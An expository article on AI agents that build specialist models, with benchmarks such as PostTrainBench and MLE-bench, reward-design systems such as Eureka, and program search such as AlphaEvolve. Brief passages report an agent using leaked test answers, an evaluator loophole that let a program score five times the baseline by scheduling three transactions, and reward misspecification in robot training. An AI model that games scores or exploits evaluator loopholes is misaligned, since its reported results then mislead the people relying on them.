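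These scores cannot be compared directly with the official ones. Gao and colleagues used a weaker processor and gave all the builders the AutoTrainess procedures. They also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published PostTrainBench runs, so the builders had less searching to do. Comparisons within the table are fairer, though the models that the researchers hosted themselves had no web search tool.

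PostTrainBench lets agents choose their training method, so its results provide little evidence about whether an agent that avoids reinforcement learning could do it. Agent² RL-Bench (Gao et al.) tests this directly by requiring an agent to design, write, debug and run a reinforcement-learning pipeline within a fixed workspace and budget.

### Skill at training without a gap to fill

All these experiments measure how much better the small model becomes. A shorter version of the benchmark, PostTrainBench-Lite, makes this explicit. Its score for each task, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

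(trained model − untrained model) / (official version − untrained model)

The formula has the same form as the one for G, the share of the gap closed, but its baseline is the small model's score instead of the builder's.

A training score can be respectable even when the new model is much worse than its builder. Suppose a builder can solve 95% of a set of programming problems by itself. It trains a small model that goes from 0% to 37%, and the official version of that model, the reference specialist, solves 70%. The training score is 37/70, or 0.53, but sending the problems to the new model instead of the builder would lower the solve rate by 58 percentage points. G is undefined here because the reference specialist is also worse than the builder.

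Function calling is the most plausible exception among the seven tests. It requires exact argument values in a fixed form, and a large model could lose points for small deviations that a specialist trained on that form would avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol's small models averaged 94.4%, which may or may not exceed GPT-5.6 Sol's own score under the same conditions.

An agent that can find data, get a training job to finish, repair a model that won't load and learn from its failures can use the same skills to train a model for a task it does poorly. Whether this fills a capability gap depends on which task it chooses and whether it can find training examples and a fair test for that task.

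### Models that do more than produce text

The most likely candidates for fine-tuning are tasks whose data a language model handles badly, such as sound recordings, sensor readings, medical scans or long biological sequences. The promoter classifier remains the clearest example, because it outperformed the model that built it when both were given the same sequences.

The training there followed the same steps as in PostTrainBench, but the model was a classifier, which may help explain why the training was so reliable. A classifier of this kind outputs two numbers, one for "promoter" and one for "not a promoter", and the larger number is the answer. It generates no text, so training doesn't have to prevent rambling, failure to stop or misplaced answers, which is much of the work in post-training a language model.

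*MMPostTrainBench* (2026) extends PostTrainBench to multimodal models, which handle inputs such as images as well as text. It scores the trained model on the target task and on other tasks, which shows whether training damaged the model's existing abilities. It also checks whether the agent submitted its best version of the model. Both are useful checks on a builder's work, but the benchmark again starts with a model to train, not a gap in the agent's own abilities. An agent that improves a small vision model fills such a gap only if the small model is better than the agent at interpreting the images.

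Published experiments with vision, speech and forecasting models rarely compare the narrow model with the AI system that built it. Researchers would only have to give the builder the same images, recordings or past measurements, ask it for direct answers and score them in the same way.

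## Where the training data come from and where they run out

The promoter classifier learned from sequences that biologists had labelled, and it would have been useless if it had learned from the builder's guesses. Even when a builder runs the training without error, the tool can fail to learn a skill that the examples don't show.

### Can a model teach a skill it lacks?

Suppose an AI system that knows almost nothing about a local dialect makes up 10,000 sentences with translations and trains a small translation model on them. The model learns the made-up words, and a million more such sentences would not improve it.

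Information theory has a general form of this objection, the *data-processing inequality*. Let W be the facts to learn, here the meanings of the dialect's words. Let M be the builder, D the training data it writes and T the specialist trained on that data. If the data depend on the facts only through what the builder knows, and the specialist learns only from the data, the four form a chain:

W → M → D → T

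It follows that

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; M)

I(W; T) is the *mutual information* between the facts and the specialist, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about the facts that the specialist removes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The specialist cannot contain more information about the dialect than the builder did.

However, the builder may be capable of more than its score B shows. If it picks the right one of two meanings 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from three attempts would be right 78% of the time. A specialist trained on these majority answers could then be more accurate than the builder's single answers without any new information.

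The limit also rises once information comes in from outside. If a native speaker marks each translation as right or wrong, and E stands for those marks, the limit becomes

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; M) + I(W; E | M)

The last term is the new information the marks give the builder about the dialect. Each mark gives at most one bit, and usually less. If the builder is right 2% of the time, the speaker nearly always marks it wrong, and a mark gives 0.14 bits on average. If the speaker instead supplied the correct word from 1,000 equally likely ones, that would give about 10 bits. A builder that is nearly always wrong therefore learns much faster from correct answers than from marks.

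### Public datasets

Public datasets supply labels, measurements and worked answers that other people produced. The builder still has to find the datasets, convert them to one format and remove the bad examples.

*DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can achieve by changing only the data, not the training code. In some steps, the agent searched the web for datasets and added them to a shared list. In others, it picked datasets from the list, cleaned and combined them, and trained a model to see whether its score rose. The system recorded every attempt and favoured lines of work that had done well or that it had rarely tried.

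On a set of past machine-learning competitions, the share in which the best attempt reached medal level rose from 35.9% to 68.2%. An average step took 32 minutes and cost less than 4 cents in model use.

New data explain only part of that gain. In a test on ten of the competitions, the full system reached medal level in nine. It reached that level in eight when it could not search for outside data, and in five when it could not look up its earlier attempts. Each competition already came with training data, so the agent could gain a lot by preparing those data better.

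PostTrainBench supplies no training data, so searching matters more there. The agent raised one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 8.5% to 31.2% on the simple average of the seven test scores, while the model's official version scored 46.9%. Du and colleagues checked 7,479 of the science examples the agent had found and saw no copies of test questions. Three of the four language models tried as builders reached about 30%, but GPT-5.4 reached only 14.6%. It made about 11 tool calls per step, compared with 41 for GLM-5, and may have stopped searching too early.

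### Stronger models and synthetic data

When no suitable dataset exists, a builder can ask a stronger model for example answers. These answers draw on what that model learned from its own training data. Gao and colleagues, for example, used sessions from frontier models to teach smaller models how to do post-training. But this method requires a model that is stronger at the task. Language models in general are weak at reading DNA, so a larger one may be little help there.

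A builder can also generate the examples itself, or have another model do it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ANDES*, turned this into a tool that an agent can call. The agent describes a skill and says how many examples it wants. The tool then

- picks settings from a tree of more than 1,000 scenarios, so that the questions don't all resemble each other
- has a language model write a question for each setting, and then an answer
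- has a language model criticise each answer, discard those that need too much repair and rewrite the rest
- reports how often the examples repeat the same line of reasoning, so that the agent can change its next request.

Without the tool, agents running GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 on PostTrainBench, no better than leaving the small models untrained. With it they scored 33.4. These are the results by subject, with DataMaster's for comparison (all in percent):

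| Test | DataMaster, before → after | Official version | ANDES, before → after | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.0 → 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 → 3.9 | 29.2 |
| School arithmetic | 9.0 → 49.4 | 87.0 | 20.4 → 72.0 | 87.0 |
| Graduate science | 18.8 → 31.0 | 30.4 | 8.5 → 27.1 | 36.2 |
| Short programs | 8.5 → 43.3 | 60.4 | 12.8 → 48.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 22.6 → 34.3 | 63.5 | 1.5 → 85.7 | 85.0 |
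| Health advice | 0.0 → 34.9 | 35.8 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 0.5 → 21.9 | 44.8 | 1.3 → 25.7 | 70.2 |

The DataMaster columns cover one small model and the ANDES columns average four, so the two systems are not directly comparable. The gain from ANDES also overstates the value of its data, because GLM-4.7 had achieved almost nothing by itself and the tool gave it a working procedure as well as examples.

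Language models both write and check the examples in ANDES. A model acting as critic can spot a thin explanation or a repeated pattern, but it often misses mistakes it would make itself. Apart from what the agent learns from test scores, the small models can learn only what the writing models already know. That is enough to improve a small model, but not to fill a gap in the model that wrote the data.

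Synthetic data can be more useful when an outside evaluator filters it, such as software that tests each candidate program by running it. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate programs are correct, and the tests accept every correct one and 2% of the wrong ones. The builder keeps 50 correct programs and 19 wrong ones, so about 72% of its new training data is correct. If only 0.5% of the candidates are correct, the same tests leave it with 5 correct programs and about 20 wrong ones. A filter therefore works best for skills that the builder already has to some degree.

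### Self-play

In a board game, a builder can produce training data from the rules alone. The rules of Connect Four determine the best move in every position, so anyone who knows them already has all the information, in the information-theoretic sense. Finding the best move still takes computation, which the data-processing inequality does not account for. A model that knows the rules but plays badly can therefore train a player much better than itself.

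AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, generates its own training data by *self-play*. A neural network takes a position and outputs likely good moves and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The system plays whole games against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the search's moves and the winner. The improved network makes the search stronger in the next round of games, which provide better training data in turn. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, starting from the rules and random weights.

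Strong play can still fall short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained their own versions of the system on Connect Four and Chomp, for which exact solvers exist. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues also trained a second version, which learned from the solver's best moves as well as from self-play. They compared 60 games by each version with the solver:

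| Game | Best moves, self-play only | Best moves, with solver's help | Games without a mistake, self-play only | Games without a mistake, with solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0 | 60 |

In Connect Four, the self-play version usually made its first mistake within the first two moves, though some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win, because the solver prefers quick wins. In Chomp, the system found every winning move in the games that Kong and colleagues examined on square boards. On these boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. No similarly simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general.

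A system can play games without mistakes and still not know the right move in every position. The version that made no mistakes on the 10×11 board chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly reached positions, many of which it might never meet in its own games.

The solver's advice added no information beyond the rules, since it was also computed from them. On a 9×10 board, Chomp has only 92,378 possible positions, and a short program can classify each as won or lost by working backwards from the end. Writing that program would fill this gap better than training a network. Self-play is more useful where solving a game exactly is impractical, as in Go. Self-play cannot supply facts that the rules leave out, so two copies of a model talking to each other would never learn what a dialect word means.

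### Simulators and reward functions

A robot simulator contains the laws of motion and facts about a particular machine, such as the weight of its parts and the limits of its joints. A controller can practise in the simulator for the equivalent of years. But if it is scored only on success, it learns nothing while every attempt fails, so engineers write a *reward function*, a formula that also gives credit for partial progress.

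In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write these formulas. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot senses and does. One of its rewards, for turning an object in a robot hand, was

reward = 0.5 × closeness to the target angle + 0.3 × closeness of the fingertips − 0.2 × excess spinning speed

GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions at a time. For each one that ran, the system trained a controller in the simulator and scored the controller on the real goal, such as whether the object reached the target angle. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 could use the record to identify and change a part that had no effect, such as a speed penalty that stayed near zero throughout. Each run had five rounds, and five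 separate runs produced up to 400 candidates per task.

Ma and colleagues tested 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. The reward functions GPT-4 wrote did at least as well as those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The team also used a series of progressively harder exercises to train a simulated hand to spin a pen. People supplied the simulator, the success score and the training algorithm, and the simulator provided the information about what worked.

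More recent work shows how much this method depends on the score and on repeated attempts. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that derives its own success score from the task description instead of using one written by a human. The average candidate fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a reward that looks right teaches the wrong behaviour. Researchers wanted a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible, but a reward for height taught it to stand tall instead of jumping, which would have taken it higher.

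### From simulation to real robots

A controller can also learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes. *DrEureka* (2024) reduces this risk by having the language model that writes the reward also choose how much to vary properties such as friction during training. On real ground, its four-legged robot walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with human-designed settings.

The controller can also do what the language model cannot. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a real robot arm on putting a box in a cupboard. When the arm followed the language model's plans directly, it hit the cupboard and never succeeded. A controller trained in simulation, using those plans as a starting point, succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. This is clear evidence that S is higher than B, although on only one task.

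*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests the rewards without training a controller. The researchers recorded people steering a real robot through successful and failed attempts, then checked which attempts the generated rewards scored higher. The guided rewards achieved 96.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, compared with 53.9% for rewards a language model wrote without guidance. A reward can pass this test and still lead a robot to learn unwanted behavior, because a robot in training will try things that the people in the recordings never did.

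Even a good simulator lacks some facts about a particular workspace, such as small errors in the camera's position. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used a few real trials alongside simulation to supply these facts. A coding agent built a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace, using a template and ready-made 3D objects. It then invented practice tasks and wrote a library of functions for controlling the robot. After each real trial, the agent corrected the simulation until it reproduced what had happened, then used the corrected version to compare possible repairs before the next trial.

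Five real trials per task, about ten minutes of robot time, were enough to produce these results over ten test attempts at each task:

| Method | Putting plates in a box | Folding a towel | Scanning barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Real trials only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulation and real trials | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The tool here is a library of code rather than a trained network, but it also needs outside information. Neither simulation nor ten minutes of measurements was enough alone. When Hu and colleagues let the coding agent control a robot step by step, the robot spent over 50 times as long waiting for the model's responses as moving, and it completed none of three barcode tasks in the time allowed. Programs written with the library completed all three.

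With more robot time, agents can learn mainly from new measurements. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve robot controllers through hours of real trials. People first provided examples of success and failure and helped the agents write software that evaluated each attempt and reset the scene. The agents then worked alone, studying the results and changing the training code or the control program.

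The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into holes, but the robot had up to eight tries each time. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate per try would be enough to reach 99% within eight. The real tries were not independent, because the robot could react to its earlier failures. All three coding agents also solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and contact were less predictable.

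### How much data pretraining can replace

Fine-tuning usually needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, since the base model has already learned something useful. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made an early estimate of the saving. They trained language models on Python code, some from scratch and others after training on ordinary text. They then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one:

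D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the amount of extra Python that pretraining replaces, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters, and N is the number of weights. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the actual data. Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves show a multiple of roughly 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, the formula's multiple falls to about 72. Pretraining therefore helps most when data are scarce. When data were plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than ones trained from scratch.

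Closely related data help more. When half the pretraining data were code in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which gives a multiple of about 1,800 in the same example. This may be why DNABERT-2 was such a useful starting point for the promoter classifier. But the numbers apply only to Python, and Hernandez and colleagues did not test classifiers or reinforcement learning.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses another formula, from earlier work by Mikami and colleagues:

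loss = (G + A × p^−a) × f^−b + L₀

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but does not change G, so a fine-tuning example used with pretraining can be worth at most ((G + A)/G)^(1/b) examples used without pretraining. With invented values of G = 1, A = 3 and b = 0.5, the limit is 16. If G is large, the builder has to find more fine-tuning data no matter how good its base model is.

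Results also vary within a single field. In *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026), each doubling of training reduced the loss by about 13% for one type of brain scan and 39% for one type of head and neck scan. A builder therefore can't look up how much data it will need, but it can train on, say, 100, 200 and 400 examples and see how quickly the score improves.

### Where the data run out

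Some gaps stay open because nobody has the data, or because the builder can't get it.

Rare events leave few examples to divide between training and testing. Suppose a mountain railway has records of ten landslips, and a builder trains a warning system on five and tests it on the other five. Even if the system detects all five, its true detection rate could be as low as 55% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A simulator could produce thousands of artificial landslips, but the system would learn the simulator's assumptions about what causes them.

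*Slow experiments* limit how often a builder can learn from its mistakes. A builder that wanted to predict the taste of new apple varieties would have to wait years for each generation of trees to bear fruit. At four years per round, the five rounds that Eureka used would take 20 years. Planting more trees gives more data per round but doesn't make them grow faster. Robot experiments have a milder version of the problem. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, the time to solve the block-pushing task fell only from about five hours to two. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes practice environments for robots. A full run uses about $15 of language-model time but keeps eight graphics processors busy for 24 hours, mostly because the system tests each environment by training a controller in it.

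*Private records* may contain the data the builder needs. A model trained on a lift manufacturer's repair logs could predict which part will fail next, but a web search won't find those logs. Similar logs invented by a language model don't help, because they contain nothing about how the real lifts fail. The builder needs the owner's permission to use the logs, or the owner has to run the training.

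*Skills with no agreed right answer* include creative writing, where ANDES fell furthest behind the official models, by almost 45 points. The table can't show whether the lack of a clear standard was the reason. People's preferences can serve as training data, but people disagree. If two editors prefer the same poem in 70% of pairs, a model can agree with only one of them on each of the other pairs. Its average agreement with the two editors therefore can't exceed 85%, however much data it has.

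## Automated search over programs and machine-learning pipelines

A builder with no examples to learn from can still find a solution by automated search if it has a reliable way to score attempts. Eureka's search for robot reward functions was small, but other systems score thousands of candidates.

### The search loop

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Finding a good arrangement is hard, but checking one is easy. The evaluator confirms that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds up the radii. The search looks for a program that outputs a good arrangement:

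```
archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose a program from the archive
    child  = ask the language model to improve parent
    score  = run child and evaluate its output
    if child is valid, and scores well or differs from the rest:
        add child and its score to the archive
return the program with the highest score
```

The language model may change one setting or replace the whole method for placing circles. If the loop always chose the best program as the parent, the archive would soon fill with near-copies of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways that AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, can avoid this. The system can develop several separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the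 best long one.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 can therefore solve the problem almost reliably when given 3,000 attempts, if two assumptions hold.

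The first assumption is that the attempts are independent. Language models tend to return to the same few ideas, so if one attempt fails, the next may fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is still 0.1%, but 3,000 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator recognises a success. As with filtered training data, the evaluator's mistakes matter most when correct answers are rare. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, it will pass about 30 wrong answers and about three correct ones.

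Building on earlier attempts can help a great deal when the evaluator gives partial credit. Suppose a solution needs two improvements, one after the other, and the model finds each in one attempt out of 1,000. If the score rises after the first improvement, the search can keep it and look for the second, and 3,000 attempts succeed about 80% of the time. If the score rises only when both are present, the model has to find them together, which happens once in a million attempts, so 3,000 attempts succeed only 0.3% of the time.

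### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this loop on the cap set problem. In the eight-dimensional version, the grid has three positions along each dimension, or 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. The language model wrote short functions that gave every point a priority, and a human-written program added points in that order, skipping any that completed a line. The best function produced a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

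*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 independent runs found the record set. At that rate, about 100 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer programs and stronger models. FunSearch typically needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. One of its best-known results is a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of numbers (matrices). The usual method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a method for complex numbers that takes 48. AlphaEvolve started from a minimal code skeleton and changed it 15 times to produce the program that found this method. Anyone can check the result with algebra, without having to trust the language model that helped find it.

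Google DeepMind's announcement also reports that AlphaEvolve was tried on more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known result on about 75% of them and improving on it in about 20%. A result better than any published one is good evidence that search can go beyond what the model could have recalled.

Users supplied much of what AlphaEvolve needed, including a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the starting code should already work correctly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts spent many months adjusting the problem and the score, because they often discovered missing constraints only when AlphaEvolve returned a solution that broke them.

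AlphaEvolve can also improve a specialist model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports its use on a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid. The share of problems for which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%. AlphaEvolve's changes to another model, which corrects DNA sequencing errors, reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. These are the company's own figures, and people had already built the specialist in both cases.

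### Smaller searches and machine-checked proofs

Later systems found new results with much simpler setups. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings, for $28 in total. The system was a single Python script that called a language model once per round and kept only the best program. People supplied a working solver to improve and an independent verifier. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to place as many 1s as possible in tables while avoiding certain patterns.

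Search can also look for proofs if a program checks each step. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's AI System Explores Research-Level Mathematics* that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine previously unsolved problems this way. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) described in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* teams of agents that improve algorithms for simulating chemistry on quantum computers, also using formal verification. A proof checker makes a wrong answer much less likely to pass as a right one, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

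### Does evolving programs beat asking again?

None of these discoveries shows that evolving programs works better than asking the model for many fresh ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared evolution with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. The first method asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for independent programs and kept the best. The second also showed the model randomly selected earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores.

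The independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on four problems, and the second method did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so chance could explain some of the differences. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve had probably spent much more. AlphaEvolve did clearly better on one problem, which was to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch it. It fitted 593 spheres, while none of the $20 searches fitted more than 438.

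How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three $20 methods also reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with such advice, but in only one of three without it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, similarly found that mentioning a relevant theorem could decide whether the search made progress.

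Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolutionary search with fresh attempts using the same number of tokens for each. An evolutionary system shows the model earlier programs before each attempt, so each proposal uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh attempt. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of attempts therefore give evolution many more tokens.

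Oved and colleagues tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini. With equal budgets, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where it was slightly behind. Its lead was 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, small changes to a good arrangement kept improving it. Gideoni and colleagues got a similar result on a Heilbronn problem, where independent attempts reached 0.0334 and the method that showed the model earlier programs reached 0.0365.

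The 8,000 independent attempts available per task limited the budgets in this comparison. Evolution was still improving at that point, while most of the independent sampling had levelled off, so a larger budget might favour evolution more.

### From tuning a model to rewriting its code

The same loop can search for a way to train a specialist model. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, did this long before language models could write code, but it searched through options that people had listed. A list with 5 types of model, 10 sizes, 10 learning rates and 4 ways to handle missing values gives 5 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 2,000 combinations. The software can find a good combination, but if the data contain the start and end points of taxi rides, it can't calculate the distance between them unless someone included that calculation as an option.

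Agents that write code have no such menu. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, describe two of them. AIDE keeps a tree in which every node is a complete training script with its score. It can draft a new script, repair one that crashed or improve a promising one. In an invented taxi example, it might start with three drafts:

- a simple linear model, with an average error of $6.10
- a set of decision trees, with an error of $4.90
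- a neural network that crashes.

AIDE could repair the network or improve the decision trees. If it adds each ride's distance to the second script and the error falls to $3.90, the new script becomes a branch under the old one, and AIDE can build further changes on it. The other drafts stay in the tree in case this branch stops improving.

MLE-STAR first searches the web for models that suit the task, which gives it a better starting script. It then runs *ablations*, tests that remove or disable one part of the script at a time. For example, if the error rises by $2 without the distance calculation but by only 1 cent without the weather data, the distance calculation is more worth improving.

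### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Engineers chose the competitions by hand from 586 candidates (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). The tasks include classifying images, predicting values from tables, and recognising whale calls. An agent gets the task and training data, usually has 24 hours, and submits predictions for a test set whose answers it can't see.

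The main measure is the share of attempts that would have won a medal on the human leaderboard. In competitions with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10% and silver the top 5%, and gold goes to the top ten teams plus 0.2% of the field. In competitions with fewer than 250 teams, a place in the top 40% is enough for bronze.

Medal rates have risen quickly since the benchmark came out. These figures are from Chan and colleagues, the official leaderboard and the comparison by Chen and colleagues:

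| Agent | Main language model | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, October 2024 | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| MLEvolve, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| MLEvolve, later version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 hours | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 hours | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 hours | 70.7% |
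| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The agents ran on different hardware, so small differences between them mean little. Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent only once with each time limit, so the increase from 53 to 57 medals with the longer limit could be partly luck. The language models also improved a lot over this period, so the table doesn't show how much better the search methods became.

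A general coding agent does fairly well without a specialised search system. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness won medals in 68% of the 22 easiest competitions. AiScientist, a system designed for long research tasks, won medals in 82%, a difference of three competitions.

### Problems with the medals

The official *MLE-bench* leaderboard has a higher entry, 77.8% from February 2026, but the agent's developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. The benchmark's maintainers list four competitions whose files reveal some or all of the answers. Those four alone could change a medal rate by 5.3 percentage points, as much as the difference between Pro² Agent's two results.

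One of the four tasks is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include the username of the person who gave the pizza, which can reveal the answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) puts the gold-medal threshold at 0.979, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1. AIDE scored 0.682 in tests by Gideoni and colleagues. Some human competitors probably used the leaked usernames, so an agent that ignores them would have little chance of a medal.

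Medals can also hide how well an agent did. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that 150 teams had perfect scores in a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, so a score of 0.99996 earns no medal. In the paper's experiments, AIDE won gold twice as often as another agent (11.8% against 5.9%), but the other agent submitted valid predictions more often and beat a larger share of human teams on average.

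MLE-bench's comparison between agents and people is rough. Kaggle doesn't release its test answers, so MLE-bench made new test sets from the competitions' training data, and agents and people were scored on different data. Agents can also use models and methods that didn't exist when people entered the older competitions.

### Medals and the builder's own ability

A medal on MLE-bench, like a high score on PostTrainBench, doesn't show that the trained model is better than its builder. MLE-bench has no scores for language models that answer the test questions directly, so B is unknown.

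Someone could easily measure B for text. In one competition, the task is to identify insulting online comments, which a language model can do by reading each one. The classifier that AIDE trained scored 0.914 in tests by Gideoni and colleagues, well above the gold threshold of 0.833. A current language model might do as well without training anything, and then there would be no gap to fill.

Many language models can also look at images, so researchers could show them the same photographs of cacti or dog breeds and score their answers. Microscope images of tissue seem more likely to require a trained classifier, because small visual details matter, but MLE-bench doesn't test whether one is needed in either case.

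A fair comparison is harder on tabular tasks. Some competitions use artificial data with meaningless column names, so a model that sees only one row has no basis for an answer. It would also need training examples, and the full table is usually too long for its input. B is probably close to chance on these tasks, but without measuring it, nobody can calculate how much of the gap the trained model closes.

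### Overfitting to the score

A search over many candidates will also find some that score well by luck. Suppose a builder tests 50 equally good candidates, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 100 questions. Chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, and the best of the 50 will score about 61% on average. The apparent gain of 11 points would be due entirely to chance.

Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they searched for *scaffolds*, fixed sequences of language-model calls, for answering mathematics questions. The searches tested about 50 to 90 scaffolds on roughly 100 questions each. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points on new questions from a later year. The new questions were probably harder, but a simple human-designed scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5 points and scored higher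 on them than all the searched ones.

Testing every candidate on many more questions would reduce this problem but would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a quick test for all candidates and a longer one for the best 20%, which they estimate costs half as much as giving every candidate the longer test. The builder still needs a separate set of questions for the final score, because the longer test also affects which candidate is selected.

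More questions don't help if the evaluator has a loophole. In experiments by Oved and colleagues, a program meant to schedule 300 transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three.

### When each score takes hours

A search can try far fewer machine-learning scripts than circle packings in the same time, because a packing is quick to check but a script has to train a model before it has a score. Three thousand attempts take 50 minutes if each takes one second to evaluate, but 125 days if each takes an hour. *MLEvolve* (2026) allows up to 500 steps in 12 hours with three running at once, an average of just over four minutes per step if the agent uses them all.

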